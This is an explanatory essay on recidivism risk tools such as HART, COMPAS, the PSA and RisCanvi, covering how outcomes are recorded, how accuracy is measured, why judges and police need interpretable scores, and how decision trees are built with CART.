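# Interpretability and accuracy in recidivism prediction for criminologists, courts and police

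## Recidivism prediction and what makes a model interpretable

Recidivism is a return to crime after earlier contact with the justice system. Criminologists have tried to predict it with statistics for almost a hundred years, and police forces, courts, prisons and parole boards in many countries now act on such predictions. The predictions come from risk tools, which are models or questionnaires that turn facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, into a risk score or a category such as low, medium or high. Few of the people who use the scores are statisticians, and some tools are black boxes, which users cannot understand because the formula is secret, too complex, or both. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) are among the researchers who argue that courts could switch to interpretable models with little or no loss of accuracy. Such models are simple enough for a person to follow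 from the inputs to the prediction (*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*). Whether the researchers are right depends partly on what "accurate" and "interpretable" mean, since each word has several meanings.

### What risk tools do and who uses them

Risk scores can affect people as early as the police station. Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, ran one of the first British tools used at this stage, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). Custody officers, who decide what happens to suspects after arrest, used it to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk. HART had 34 predictors, 29 of which concerned prior offending, according to *HART system to assess risk of new offending* (UKAuthority). *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) explains that a moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for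 Checkpoint, a programme that aimed to reduce reoffending without a prosecution. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) attributes this to the resources needed to keep the model up to date and under proper legal and ethical oversight.

After an arrest, a judge may have to decide whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what conditions. Many US courts consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at this point. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, the organisation that supports the tool, lists its nine factors, which include age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. According to APPR, pretrial staff look up these factors in local databases and software computes the scores. The judge sees the scores and a local policy that matches them to release conditions,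 and makes the final decision.

Wang and colleagues find that recidivism prediction tools are used most in bail, parole and social services. The tools are used less in sentencing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the principle in American criminal justice that people should be punished for crimes they have committed, not for crimes they might commit. Some tools are used at several stages. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that draws on 137 questionnaire items and is used in bail, parole and sentencing decisions.

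Prisons use risk scores to decide how to hold people and when to let them go. The US federal prison system's tool, PATTERN, uses four historical factors and eleven that can change during a sentence, such as misconduct. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, explains that prisoners can earn credits toward an earlier transfer out of prison, but those at medium or high risk must petition the warden before the credits count. For reassessments, staff press a button and the software pulls the data; until August 2021 they calculated the risk scores by hand. Michigan's corrections department scheduled a pilot for 1 December 2026 of a new classification system that predicts violence inside prison rather than recidivism. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that its security levels affect how freely prisoners move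 and what training they can take.

Parole boards usually weigh a score along with other evidence. In Louisiana, however, only prisoners with a low-risk rating qualify for parole, and ProPublica found no other state that uses scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population. Catalonia's arrangement is more typical. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff use a tool named RisCanvi in evaluations that judges consider when they rule on parole (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). British probation services use the Offender Group Reconviction Scale for supervision after sentence.

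These users usually trained in a field other than statistics, such as policing for custody officers, law for judges and clinical work for psychologists. The instruction that comes with the PSA is largely about running it correctly. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) offers courts implementation training and a help desk, and requires checks that staff score and report accurately.

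| Tool | Inputs | Output | Outcome it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HART | 34 predictors | Three risk levels | Return to police custody within two years |
| PSA | 9 factors | Two scores from 1 to 6 and a violence flag | Missed hearing, new arrest or new violent arrest before trial |
| COMPAS | 137 questionnaire items | Scores from 1 to 10 | New general or violent crime |
| PATTERN | 15 factors | Four risk levels | Any arrest, or return to federal custody, after release |
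| RisCanvi | 43 factors | Three risk levels | New prison sentence, actually served, within five years |

### How the outcome is recorded

Developers build a model from the records of people whose later history they already know. Each record needs a label, recidivist or not. Because nobody can observe reoffending directly, developers base the label on a recorded arrest, charge, conviction or prison term.

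Arrest is the earliest and broadest of these. The PSA's version even includes a citation or summons, where the police never take the person into custody. Wang and colleagues chose a stricter label for their own models, a new charge within six months or two years that ends in a conviction. This excludes people whom a court clears, but also guilty people whose cases collapse. Imprisonment is narrower still. Singh and Castillo point out that because courts can be slow, a person may finish one prison term and then go back for a crime that predates it, so a return to prison does not always mean a new crime. To label 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons, they had to turn the legal rules into an algorithm and correct it repeatedly against the judgment of specialists in sentence enforcement. By their count, 39% of the releases ended in recidivism within five years. The US Bureau of Prisons reports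 about 45% within three years, but it counts any re-arrest or return to prison, so we can't tell from the two figures which country's prisoners reoffend more.

An arrest label has a deeper fault, since an arrest requires both that someone offends and that the police catch them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined how often violent offences known to police led to an arrest in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, limited to cases with one offender and one victim. On average across states, 73% of murders, 63% of aggravated assaults, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes did. These shares would be lower if they included unreported offences. A tool that learns from arrests will therefore understate the risk from some groups, especially sex offenders.

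The chance of arrest depends on place as much as on offence. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in Nashville. Suppose 100 former prisoners in each city each commit one simple assault, and police hear of them all. At those rates, arrest records would show 26 recidivists in Memphis and 54 in Nashville, and a model trained on those records with home address as an input would rate the Nashville group about twice as dangerous.

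The direction of the racial disparity in arrests depends on the offence. In these data, police arrested White offenders more often than Black offenders for assault and robbery, largely because agencies with a higher share of Black offenders made fewer arrests overall. For drug and traffic offences, where officers actively look for violations, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses the COMPAS data to estimate a gap of 12% to 19% between the recorded recidivism of Black and White people who are otherwise similar. It treats bias in arrests as the likely cause, though not a proven one. Developers have no standard correction to apply, because the size and even the direction of the distortion vary by offence and city.

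### Measuring how well a tool predicts

Michigan officials expect their new system to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately. Cartwright notes that the officials did not explain in their announcement how they calculated this figure. It could refer to any of several measures, which often give different results. All of them compare predictions with the recorded label, so any problem with that label also affects the measure.

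An invented example shows how they work. Of 100 people, 30 reoffend and 70 do not. A tool labels 40 of them high risk and 60 low risk, with these results:

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Low risk | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of people whom the tool labelled correctly. It labelled 20 reoffenders as high risk and 50 non-reoffenders as low risk, so its accuracy is 70%. Labelling everyone low risk would also be 70% accurate, because all 70 people who do not reoffend would get the right label, but it would miss every reoffender.

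Two error rates show the difference. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool labelled high risk, here 20 out of 70, or 29%. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it labelled low risk, here 10 out of 30, or 33%. Labelling everyone low risk would lower the false positive rate to zero but raise the false negative rate to 100%. A false positive may keep someone in jail who would have done no harm, and a false negative may lead to the release of someone who goes on to hurt another person. Statistics cannot determine how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid errors of the other.

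The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties conventionally counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 30 reoffenders and 70 non-reoffenders in the example form 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs. In 20 × 50 = 1,000 of them, the reoffender has the high label and the non-reoffender has the low one. In another 900, both have the same label, so these count as 450. The AUC is therefore (1,000 + 450) / 2,100, or about 0.69. If everyone had the same label, every pair would be a tie and the AUC would be 0.5.

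Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Suppose the tool assigns a risk of 50% to people labelled high and 17% to people labelled low. It is well calibrated, because 20 of the 40 people labelled high and 10 of the 60 labelled low reoffended. If it assigned 80% to the high label instead, its accuracy and AUC would not change, but a judge who took that number at face value would greatly overestimate the risk. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because a tool that gave all 100 people a risk of 30% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help distinguish between them.

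The same problems occur in real tools. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (Travaini, Pacchioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies, in which the best models had AUCs between 0.69 and 0.78. Two models of sexual recidivism were 96% accurate, compared with an average of 81%, but their AUCs were an ordinary 0.73 and 0.77. Few people in such samples commit another sexual offence, so a model can be very accurate by predicting that hardly anyone will. Overall accuracy can also hide where the errors fall. When researchers tested HART on nearly 15,000 custody events that they had not used to build it, its accuracy was 62.8%, compared with the 68.5% they had estimated during construction. Among people who had a high-risk outcome, accuracy dropped from 72.6% to 52.7%, so HART put nearly half of them in a lower category. Calibration can also fail for only some groups. The US Department of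 Justice found in a review that PATTERN's general recidivism models overpredict risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people.

### Two kinds of black box

None of these measures requires anyone to look inside the model, so people can use them on a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two reasons a model may be a black box. Its function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary.

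HART was hard to interpret because it was so complicated. It was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a sequence of questions. HART had 509 trees and more than 4.2 million decision points. Oswald and colleagues note that the force could have published all of it, but a reader would still have needed a huge amount of time and effort to understand it.

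A secret point table, by contrast, is simple but closed. COMPAS is close to this, if its documentation is right. Rudin and colleagues quote a formula that multiplies age, age at first arrest and a few questionnaire subscales by weights and adds up the results. The arithmetic is easy, but the company does not disclose the weights, and outsiders cannot check that COMPAS uses this formula. When Rudin and colleagues plotted scores from a Florida county against age, they did not find the straight-line relationship that the documentation implies.

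The distinction matters in practice because secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A court order or a purchasing contract can require a secret formula to be disclosed, but the same order for a random forest would produce a file that no judge or defence lawyer could understand.

### The three parts of interpretability

An open model is not necessarily interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used the word "interpretable" without defining it. He divided what they seemed to mean into three properties, which later writers have largely kept.

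A model is simulatable if a person can redo its whole calculation from the inputs in reasonable time. The PSA easily meets this standard. Suppose a 21-year-old has a charge already pending, one past misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the last two years. *PSA Scoring Grids*, from NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, gives 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. A fixed rule then converts the total of 7 points to a new-arrest score on a scale of 1 to 6. APPR prohibits staff from scoring by hand because people make mistakes, but it requires every report to show the person's result on each of the nine factors, so a defence lawyer can check the sum.

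Lipton doesn't specify how long a reasonable time is, and he concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. However, the path that one person takes through a tree can be short even when the whole tree is enormous. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) deals with this by capping the depth of its trees. Ma, Nakamura and colleagues, in *EADTC*, credit random forests with good simulatability because one can trace a path through each tree that agrees with the final prediction. For HART, that could mean tracing hundreds of paths for a single suspect, which is hard to call reasonable. Ma and colleagues themselves rate forests well below single trees for overall interpretability.

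Decomposability means that a person can understand what each input and weight in the model means. In the PSA, a pending charge adds three times as many points to the new-arrest score as a past misdemeanor conviction, and a judge can see that weighting and disagree with it. By contrast, one tool in the review by Travaini and colleagues draws on neurocognitive tests, with inputs such as timings from a computerised balloon task. A parole officer could add up numbers like these without knowing what any of them stood for. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) holds that a simulatable model is always decomposable as well, which is true only if simulating a model means reasoning about it and not just repeating the arithmetic. Lipton warns that weights that look intuitive can change, and even switch sign, depending on which other factors the model includes. The three points for a pending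 charge therefore apply to this particular set of nine factors and do not measure how much a pending charge causes anyone to offend.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, the method that produced the model from the data. RisCanvi uses logistic regression, a standard technique that fits one weight to each factor, and mathematicians can prove that training a linear model of this kind leads to a single solution. Singh and Castillo built alternative point systems for Catalonia with a solver that either certifies that it has found the best one or reports how far from the best its result could be. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee. Algorithmic transparency matters most to whoever has to audit or retrain the tool and least to a custody officer. It does not guarantee a readable model, since a statistician can explain in a few minutes how to grow a random forest that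 ends up with 4.2 million decision points.

All three properties belong to the model itself, whereas a post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin says it is most often a second model that imitates most of the black box's behaviour. Lipton compares it to the reasons people give for their own decisions, which may have little to do with the brain processes behind them. Such explanations can still be informative, and they appeal to developers because they leave the black box and its predictive performance unchanged. But the model may have made its forecast in a different way from the one the explanation describes, so an officer who understands the explanation may still not understand the model.

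## Why the people who use a risk score need to see its reasons

A risk score is advisory, and the custody officer or judge who uses it is responsible for the decision. That person has to catch wrong inputs, add facts that the tool lacks, and notice when an agency uses the tool outside its purpose. To do so, they need to see which facts counted and how much, so they can't rely on the score as most people rely on a thermometer, without knowing how it works. Knowing the tool's accuracy is no substitute, because accuracy is measured across a population and the decision concerns one person. Each step of this argument has a documented case behind it, though some of the cases are weaker than the people who cite them suggest.

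### A person answers for the decision

Agencies usually present risk tools as advice, and courts have accepted them partly for that reason. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years after COMPAS rated him high risk. Loomis objected that the formula was secret, but in 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him, stressing that judges were free to discount the score. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote the law professor Brandon Garrett on the irony of this ruling. The judge understood the calculation no better than the defence did, and so had little basis for deciding when to discount the score.

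In Louisiana, a rating above low risk rules out parole, so nobody weighs the score against anything else. The argument that decision-makers need to see the reasons for a score therefore does not apply there, but prisoners still have an interest in those reasons because they may want to dispute the rating.

### Wrong inputs

Glenn Rodríguez had spent about 26 years in custody when he came before a New York parole board in July 2016. At 16 he had taken part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, and he had a job and a place to live waiting for him. The board refused parole and cited his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), by the defence lawyer Rebecca Wexler, traces that score to question 19 on the form, where a staff member had ticked yes to "Does this person appear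 to have notable disciplinary issues?"

Rodríguez found the mistake by reading his form, but the weights are secret, so he could not tell how it had affected his score. He worked it out by comparing forms with other prisoners. One man had the same answers except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale after staff changed only that answer from yes to no. In September the coordinator responsible for the form agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. The board saw the old score again in January 2017 but this time released him.

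Rudin and colleagues conclude from the case that people must be able to see the scoring as well as their inputs. They say Rodríguez failed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Wexler gave a similar summary in The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). In her longer account, however, Rodríguez gathered enough evidence of the effect to convince the coordinator, and the prison still did not change the score. A published formula would have saved him that work and let the board recalculate the score at the hearing, but it would not have forced the prison to correct the form. Rudin and colleagues also describe the error as one in his criminal history, but it was in an evaluator's opinion. Such errors are harder to catch because nobody can check an opinion against a court file.

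Typing errors may be more common. Rudin considers what would happen if staff got 1% of entries wrong. With 137 questionnaire items, and errors scattered at random, about 75% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁷). Many of these errors would be harmless. The COMPAS score for violent recidivism uses at most 26 of the items, so up to about 23% of people would have an error that could affect it. The PSA uses nine factors, so the share would be about 9%.

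Some scores in the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, look like the result of such errors. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest possible score for violence. They could not tell whether someone had left out his record or the formula had given it little weight, and a judge with the same printout could not have told either.

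Even with an open formula, people catch errors only if they check for them. Rudin and colleagues report a case from California where the scoring system was very simple, but a mistyped entry made a defendant's criminal history look much shorter than it was. He went free before trial and murdered a bystander.

### Facts the tool does not have

Like every tool, COMPAS leaves something out. It does not consider how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. One man in the Florida data was charged with kidnapping, had no earlier record, and received the lowest score. The instructions leave judges to combine the current crime with the score, but a judge who assumes that the score already includes the crime will not do so.

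The opposite mistake is to count a fact twice. A judge who saw only the final PSA score might notice a pending charge in the file and raise their estimate of the risk, although the score already includes the charge.

Judges also need to know how much each fact counts towards the score. Suppose a defendant has just joined a drug treatment programme that appears in no database. Rudin and colleagues argue that a judge who does not know how many points age or past convictions contributed cannot work out how much the treatment should change the score. The judge can guess at an adjustment, ignore the score, or accept it more or less as it stands. Accepting it in effect makes the score the decision, although it was meant only as advice.

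An open point table gives judges only a rough scale for adjusting a score, because the points for the listed factors do not show how many to assign to an unlisted one, such as a treatment programme. Rudin and colleagues mention the option of restricting the judge's freedom, for instance by allowing outside facts to lower a score but never to raise it. Finding out whether judges who see the reasons make better adjustments in practice would require experiments and court records.

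### Use outside the tool's purpose

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) says COMPAS was intended for deciding which defendants are eligible for probation or treatment. Its creator, Tim Brennan, said he "wanted to stay away from the courts". But judges came to consult it when sentencing.

In Broward County the mismatch concerns bail. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) notes that the county uses COMPAS mainly before trial. COMPAS includes a separate score for that stage, which predicts misconduct while a defendant awaits trial, but according to Rudin and colleagues the county made its release decisions with the parole score. Parole concerns people who have already served part of a sentence, whereas bail concerns people who have not yet been convicted of the current charge. The general recidivism score also covers a longer period, two years, and a defendant who is a serious risk over that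 time may be a small one over the three months before a trial.

A plain label would probably help a bail judge more here than seeing the weights. One line on the report could state what outcome the score predicts, over what period, and what kind of people it was based on. The judge would then see the mismatch even if the formula stayed secret. This part of the argument supports disclosure but does not by itself rule out black boxes.

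RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, has a milder version of the problem. Singh and Castillo explain that its risk levels inform parole, changes in the conditions of a sentence, and the design of rehabilitation programmes. A forecast of return to prison is relevant to parole, but a psychologist planning a programme needs to know which of the 43 factors raised the risk and whether they can change. Twenty-three of them can, including level of education, and these are also the ones that go out of date. Staff should in principle reassess every prisoner every six months, but most records have longer gaps. A psychologist who sees only the word "high" cannot tell how recent the information behind it is.

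### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Even if a tool's developers have shown that it is accurate overall, its score for a particular person may be wrong. In the earlier example of 100 people, the tool was 70% accurate, but half of the 40 people it labelled high risk did not reoffend, and the 70% figure doesn't show which half. The figure would also stay almost the same if a clerk entered the wrong age for one person. A test on real cases already includes the usual number of clerical errors, so the published figure can be correct while the score in a particular file is wrong. Rudin similarly says in Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* that with a black box, it is difficult to tell whether a prediction is valid in an individual case.

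Sometimes users cannot check the accuracy figure either. Michigan expects a 30% improvement from its new prisoner classification system, but the corrections department's announcement, reproduced by the local radio station WHMI in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, does not explain the figure. The department developed the system with Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit, after assaults on prison staff across the United States rose by 77% between 2019 and 2024. It selected certain men's prisons for the pilot.

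The missing calculation matters because an official could describe two very different results as a 30% gain. Suppose that a prison holds 1,000 people, 100 of whom will commit violence, and that the old system puts 200 people in high security, including 50 of the 100. To catch 30% more of the violent prisoners, the new system would have to catch 65. It could do this with the same 200 places, which would be a real improvement, or by putting 300 people in high security, which would raise the number held there who would have harmed nobody from 150 to 235.

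Cartwright lists other things the department has not explained, including what information goes into the assessments, whether staff can override them, and how it will detect bias. It is also unclear whether the system uses AI. The department says it will test the tool in the pilot before considering wider use, so a proper account of its accuracy may follow. But an officer could not learn from that account why a particular prisoner had moved from Level II to Level IV, and the prisoner would still have nothing to dispute except the result.

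### What criminologists, courts and police each need

Criminologists need to compare a model with what they know about crime, such as that adults generally become less likely to reoffend as they get older. Rudin and colleagues used the lowest score at each age to estimate that the raw COMPAS score for general recidivism falls by 0.056 per year up to about age 33, by 0.033 per year from then until about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the straight-line formula in its manual was an informal description for practitioners.

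The relationship between age and crime has changed sharply in many parts of the United States, so a formula built on an outdated age curve could produce inaccurate scores for a whole generation. Criminologists could find and correct the error if they had the formula and, preferably, the data. They need to see the whole model, but they can take weeks to study it.

A judge has less time and needs less detail about the model but more about the case. The judge needs to know which facts raised or lowered the defendant's score, by how much, and what the tool ignored. Judges have to give reasons that the defendant can answer and a higher court can review, and neither can do so if the only reason given is that the software rated the defendant high risk.

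Northpointe has said that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues object that "the agency" does not include the person being scored. It may not include the decision-maker either. According to Washington Monthly, the parole board had no more idea than Rodríguez did of how COMPAS calculated his score.

Police officers have to decide quickly and may have to justify the decision much later. Suppose that two men arrested in Durham for the same offence got different forecasts from HART, so that only one was eligible for Checkpoint, and that the other complained six months later. With a short point table, the officer could have read the deciding factors in a minute at the custody desk and kept the sheet as a record. With HART, the officer could truthfully have said only that hundreds of decision trees had put one man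 in the moderate-risk group and the other in the high-risk group. He could have shown that he followed the procedure, but he could not have explained why the two men's forecasts differed.

### Human judges are opaque too

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues have argued that people who demand transparency from algorithms apply a double standard, because they accept much less from human decision-makers such as judges, whose minds nobody can inspect.

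The objection has some force, because Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which statistical models were more reliable than human intuition. A transparency rule that drove courts back to intuition could therefore leave defendants worse off. Rudin and colleagues accept this and oppose calls to abolish pretrial risk tools. They expect judges without data to be more biased and less consistent, and they consider a formula easier to correct than a judge.

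Holding risk tools to the same standard as people would still require reasons for their scores. Courts expect judges to explain their decisions with facts that a lawyer can dispute, such as the number of past convictions, not with an account of their brain activity. Unlike an unexplained score, a point table meets this standard.

There are also reasons to expect more of a tool than of a person, and the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have defended a double standard for some situations. A judge's mistaken belief about young offenders affects the cases in one courtroom, but the same mistake in a formula affects every court that uses it. It is also much easier to make a tool open to inspection, since a company can publish its formula but no one can publish exactly how a judge weighs a case.

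A judge's reasoning is already hard to see, and a risk score that hides its reasons makes the decision even harder to follow. If the judge defers to the score, neither the judge nor the defendant understands the main ground for the decision. If the judge departs from it, nobody can tell whether the judge's reason for departing was already counted in the score.

### Whether proof of accuracy can take the place of reasons

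A different objection comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can be justified in relying on tools that nobody can explain if those tools have proved accurate. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it was effective.

The comparison with medicine is weakest on feedback. A doctor can usually see whether a patient recovers, and a trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. A parole board that keeps a man in prison never learns whether he would have reoffended, so its records don't show when keeping someone in prison was a mistake. The doctor also knows which drug the patient took and at what dose, while a board using a secret score cannot tell whether the score was calculated from the right facts, as Rodríguez's case showed.

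The evidence that the tools work is also weaker in criminal justice. When a reoffender is paired with a non-reoffender, even the best models in the review by Travaini and colleagues give the non-reoffender the higher risk score in 22% to 31% of pairs, ignoring ties. London's argument would be stronger for a tool that misranked one pair in a hundred.

A related proposal is to have independent experts test the tool. Perhaps judges would then not need to inspect its formula, just as airline passengers do not inspect engines. Such testing does find serious faults. An external audit of RisCanvi found a high rate of false negatives, and false positive rates that differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. In a reply to Rudin and colleagues, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed to studies of a health insurance algorithm and of face analysis software. In both cases,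 simple statistics on the results were enough to reveal unfairness without anyone having to understand the model.

Rudin and colleagues agree that such checks are valuable, but independent validation of risk tools has often fallen short of what the proposal assumes. Some validation studies of COMPAS use data that outsiders cannot see. A good result in one place also may not hold in another. Wang and colleagues trained models in Florida and Kentucky and found that they tended to predict less well in the other state than in the one where they were trained. Populations also change, so a test from five years ago may describe people quite unlike those now in custody.

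Better testing could solve these problems, so they do not refute the proposal. Its main limit is that testing evaluates the tool, not the information in a particular person's file or how someone uses the score. An audit can show that RisCanvi misses too many reoffenders, but a psychologist cannot learn from it that one prisoner's answers are a year old, and a judge reading a COMPAS score would still need a reminder that it ignores the current charge. Airline passengers can leave the engines to an inspector because they don't have to adjust them in flight, but judges and parole boards have to adjust risk scores because no database holds all the relevant facts.

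### Three meanings of "as much as accuracy"

Someone who accepts the argument may say that interpretability matters as much as accuracy. This can mean three things, which lead to different purchases. Suppose a county must choose between a black box with an AUC of 0.76 and an open point table with an AUC of 0.74.

If the phrase means equal weight, the county should weigh accuracy against interpretability and might accept a lower AUC in return for a readable model. But interpretability, unlike AUC, has no scale. Rudin holds that it depends on the field and can have no all-purpose definition, so nobody can say how many hundredths of AUC the county should give up for a readable table. Officials could use this reading to defend buying either model.

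As a tie-breaker, interpretability counts only between tools that are equally accurate. The county would then buy the black box, unless it judged a gap of 0.02 too small to matter. This reading is the easiest to defend, because anyone who sees any value in reasons should accept it. It could still rule out most black boxes if Rudin is right that interpretable models for this kind of data need not be less accurate, because ties would then be common.

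The third possibility is to require every tool to meet a minimum standard of transparency. The county would compare only tools whose users can see which facts counted and how much, and would exclude the black box however accurate it was. It would also need to set a minimum for accuracy, because a completely transparent tool can still predict no better than a coin toss.

People who use a risk score should at least be able to see how each answer on the form affects it. An extra 0.02 of AUC does not help a parole board find a wrong answer, so it cannot make up for hiding those effects. A simple sheet like the PSA's would meet this requirement.

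If Michigan's system turns out to be a black box that predicts violence much better, though, a strict minimum would keep it out of prisons where it might prevent assaults. Rudin writes that she has yet to encounter a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but she allows that one could exist. A sensible rule for that case might depend on how easily staff can undo the decision. Closer supervision for a week is easy to reverse, so a black box might be tolerable there. Refusing parole can keep a person in prison for another year, and the board should not do that based on a number it cannot explain.

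## How decision trees and point tables reach a prediction

A parole board that has to explain a risk score needs a model it can follow. For recidivism, this is usually a decision tree, which sorts people by a sequence of questions, or a point table, which adds up points for risk factors. The sociologist Ernest Burgess published a point system for parole in 1928, and in 2005 Richard Berk and colleagues used decision trees to help the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department forecast domestic violence. Both kinds of model look like rules of thumb that an experienced officer might have written down, but a computer can build them from the records of past cases. The method used to build them matters to users because, from the same records, one method may produce a short, sensible rule and another a long or odd one.

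### Growing a tree

The best-known method for building a decision tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which dates from 1984. It starts with everyone in one group and finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the people who reoffended from those who did not.

To compare questions, the program measures how mixed a group is, often with the Gini impurity. With two outcomes, this equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group who reoffended. It is the chance that two random draws from the group differ in outcome, if the first person is put back before the second draw. It is 0 when everyone had the same outcome and 0.5, its maximum, when the group is evenly divided.

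Suppose the records cover 200 released prisoners, 80 of whom had a new arrest within two years. Then p is 0.4 and the Gini impurity is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The program now tries every question that the data allow. A fact such as "has a pending charge" gives one question, but age gives dozens, because the program can divide people at 19, at 20, at 21 and so on. Each question produces two groups, and the program averages their impurities, giving the larger group more weight. Two of the candidates might look like this:

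| Question | New arrests if yes | New arrests if no | Weighted Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more prior arrests? | 52 of 80 (Gini 0.455) | 28 of 120 (Gini 0.358) | 0.397 |
| Under 25? | 33 of 60 (Gini 0.495) | 47 of 140 (Gini 0.446) | 0.461 |

For prior arrests, the average is 0.4 × 0.455 + 0.6 × 0.358, or about 0.397. That is 0.083 lower than the starting value, while the age question lowers it by only 0.019. If no other question does better, prior arrests becomes the first split in the tree. Wang and colleagues say that CART picks the split with the largest information gain, a term that usually refers to entropy, another measure of how mixed a group is. The two measures mostly produce similar trees. Other methods, such as CHAID, choose splits with statistical tests.

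The program then repeats the search inside each of the two groups. Suppose that among the 80 people with five or more arrests, the best question is whether they are under 30. Of the 48 who are, 38 had a new arrest, compared with 14 of the 32 who are 30 or older. Among the 120 people with fewer arrests, suppose the best question is whether they had a charge in the last three years. Of the 40 who did, 16 had a new arrest, compared with 12 of the 80 who did not.

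The splitting could continue until each final group, or leaf, held one person. Such a tree would fit the 200 people perfectly but predict poorly for the next 200, because it would treat chance patterns in the records as rules. Developers therefore set a stopping rule, such as a minimum group size or, as Wang and colleagues did, a maximum number of questions in a row.

Stopping early can miss useful questions, because a question that barely improves the predictions sometimes leads to one that improves them a lot. The usual practice with CART is to grow the tree too large and then prune it, removing the branches that add too little. One way to choose these branches is to set a penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, a branch stays only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point for each leaf it adds.

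In the example, each leaf gets the label that fits most of its members. With the prior-arrests question alone, the tree mislabels 28 people on each side, or 28% of the 200. Adding the age question reduces this to 26%, so that question stays. Pruning removes the question about recent charges because it changes no one's label, since most people in both of its groups had no new arrest. But that question separates people with a 40% risk from people with a 15% risk. How to prune therefore depends on whether the tree is for an agency that needs only a yes or no, or for a judge who would find the size of the risk useful.

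### Reading a path as a reason

After pruning, the tree has three leaves:

- five or more prior arrests and under 30: 79% had a new arrest
- five or more prior arrests and 30 or over: 44%
- fewer than five prior arrests: 23%

Suppose a 27-year-old man in custody has five prior arrests. The custody officer can explain the prediction by reading his path through the tree aloud: "You have at least five prior arrests and you are under 30. Of the 48 people like that in our records, 38 were arrested again within two years."

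The man can challenge this prediction. If one of the arrests belongs to somebody else with the same name, he has only four and moves to the leaf with a 23% risk. His lawyer can work this out without a computer, and can also see what the tree leaves out, such as whether the man has a job or how long ago the arrests were.

In the same example, a single additional arrest raises the man's predicted risk from 23% to 79%. It is implausible that a fifth arrest more than triples a person's actual risk. The small tree puts the cut-off at five only because the Gini impurity was lowest there. Adding more questions would make the change more gradual but the tree harder to read.

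### Searching beyond the best next question

CART picks the best question at each point and never goes back to reconsider it. Computer scientists call this a greedy method. It can fail when two facts matter only in combination. Suppose that supervision after release helps people with long criminal records but disrupts the lives of people with short ones, and that 200 new cases look like this:

| New arrests | Supervised | Not supervised |
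|---|---|---|
| Long record | 5 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Short record | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Splitting by record gives two groups of 100 with 40 new arrests each, and so does splitting by supervision. Either split leaves the weighted Gini at 0.48, so CART would choose any other question that lowered it even slightly. Splitting by both would have lowered it to 0.30. Real records are rarely this neat, but in milder cases a greedy method can still build a much longer tree than necessary. Rudin warns that it might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

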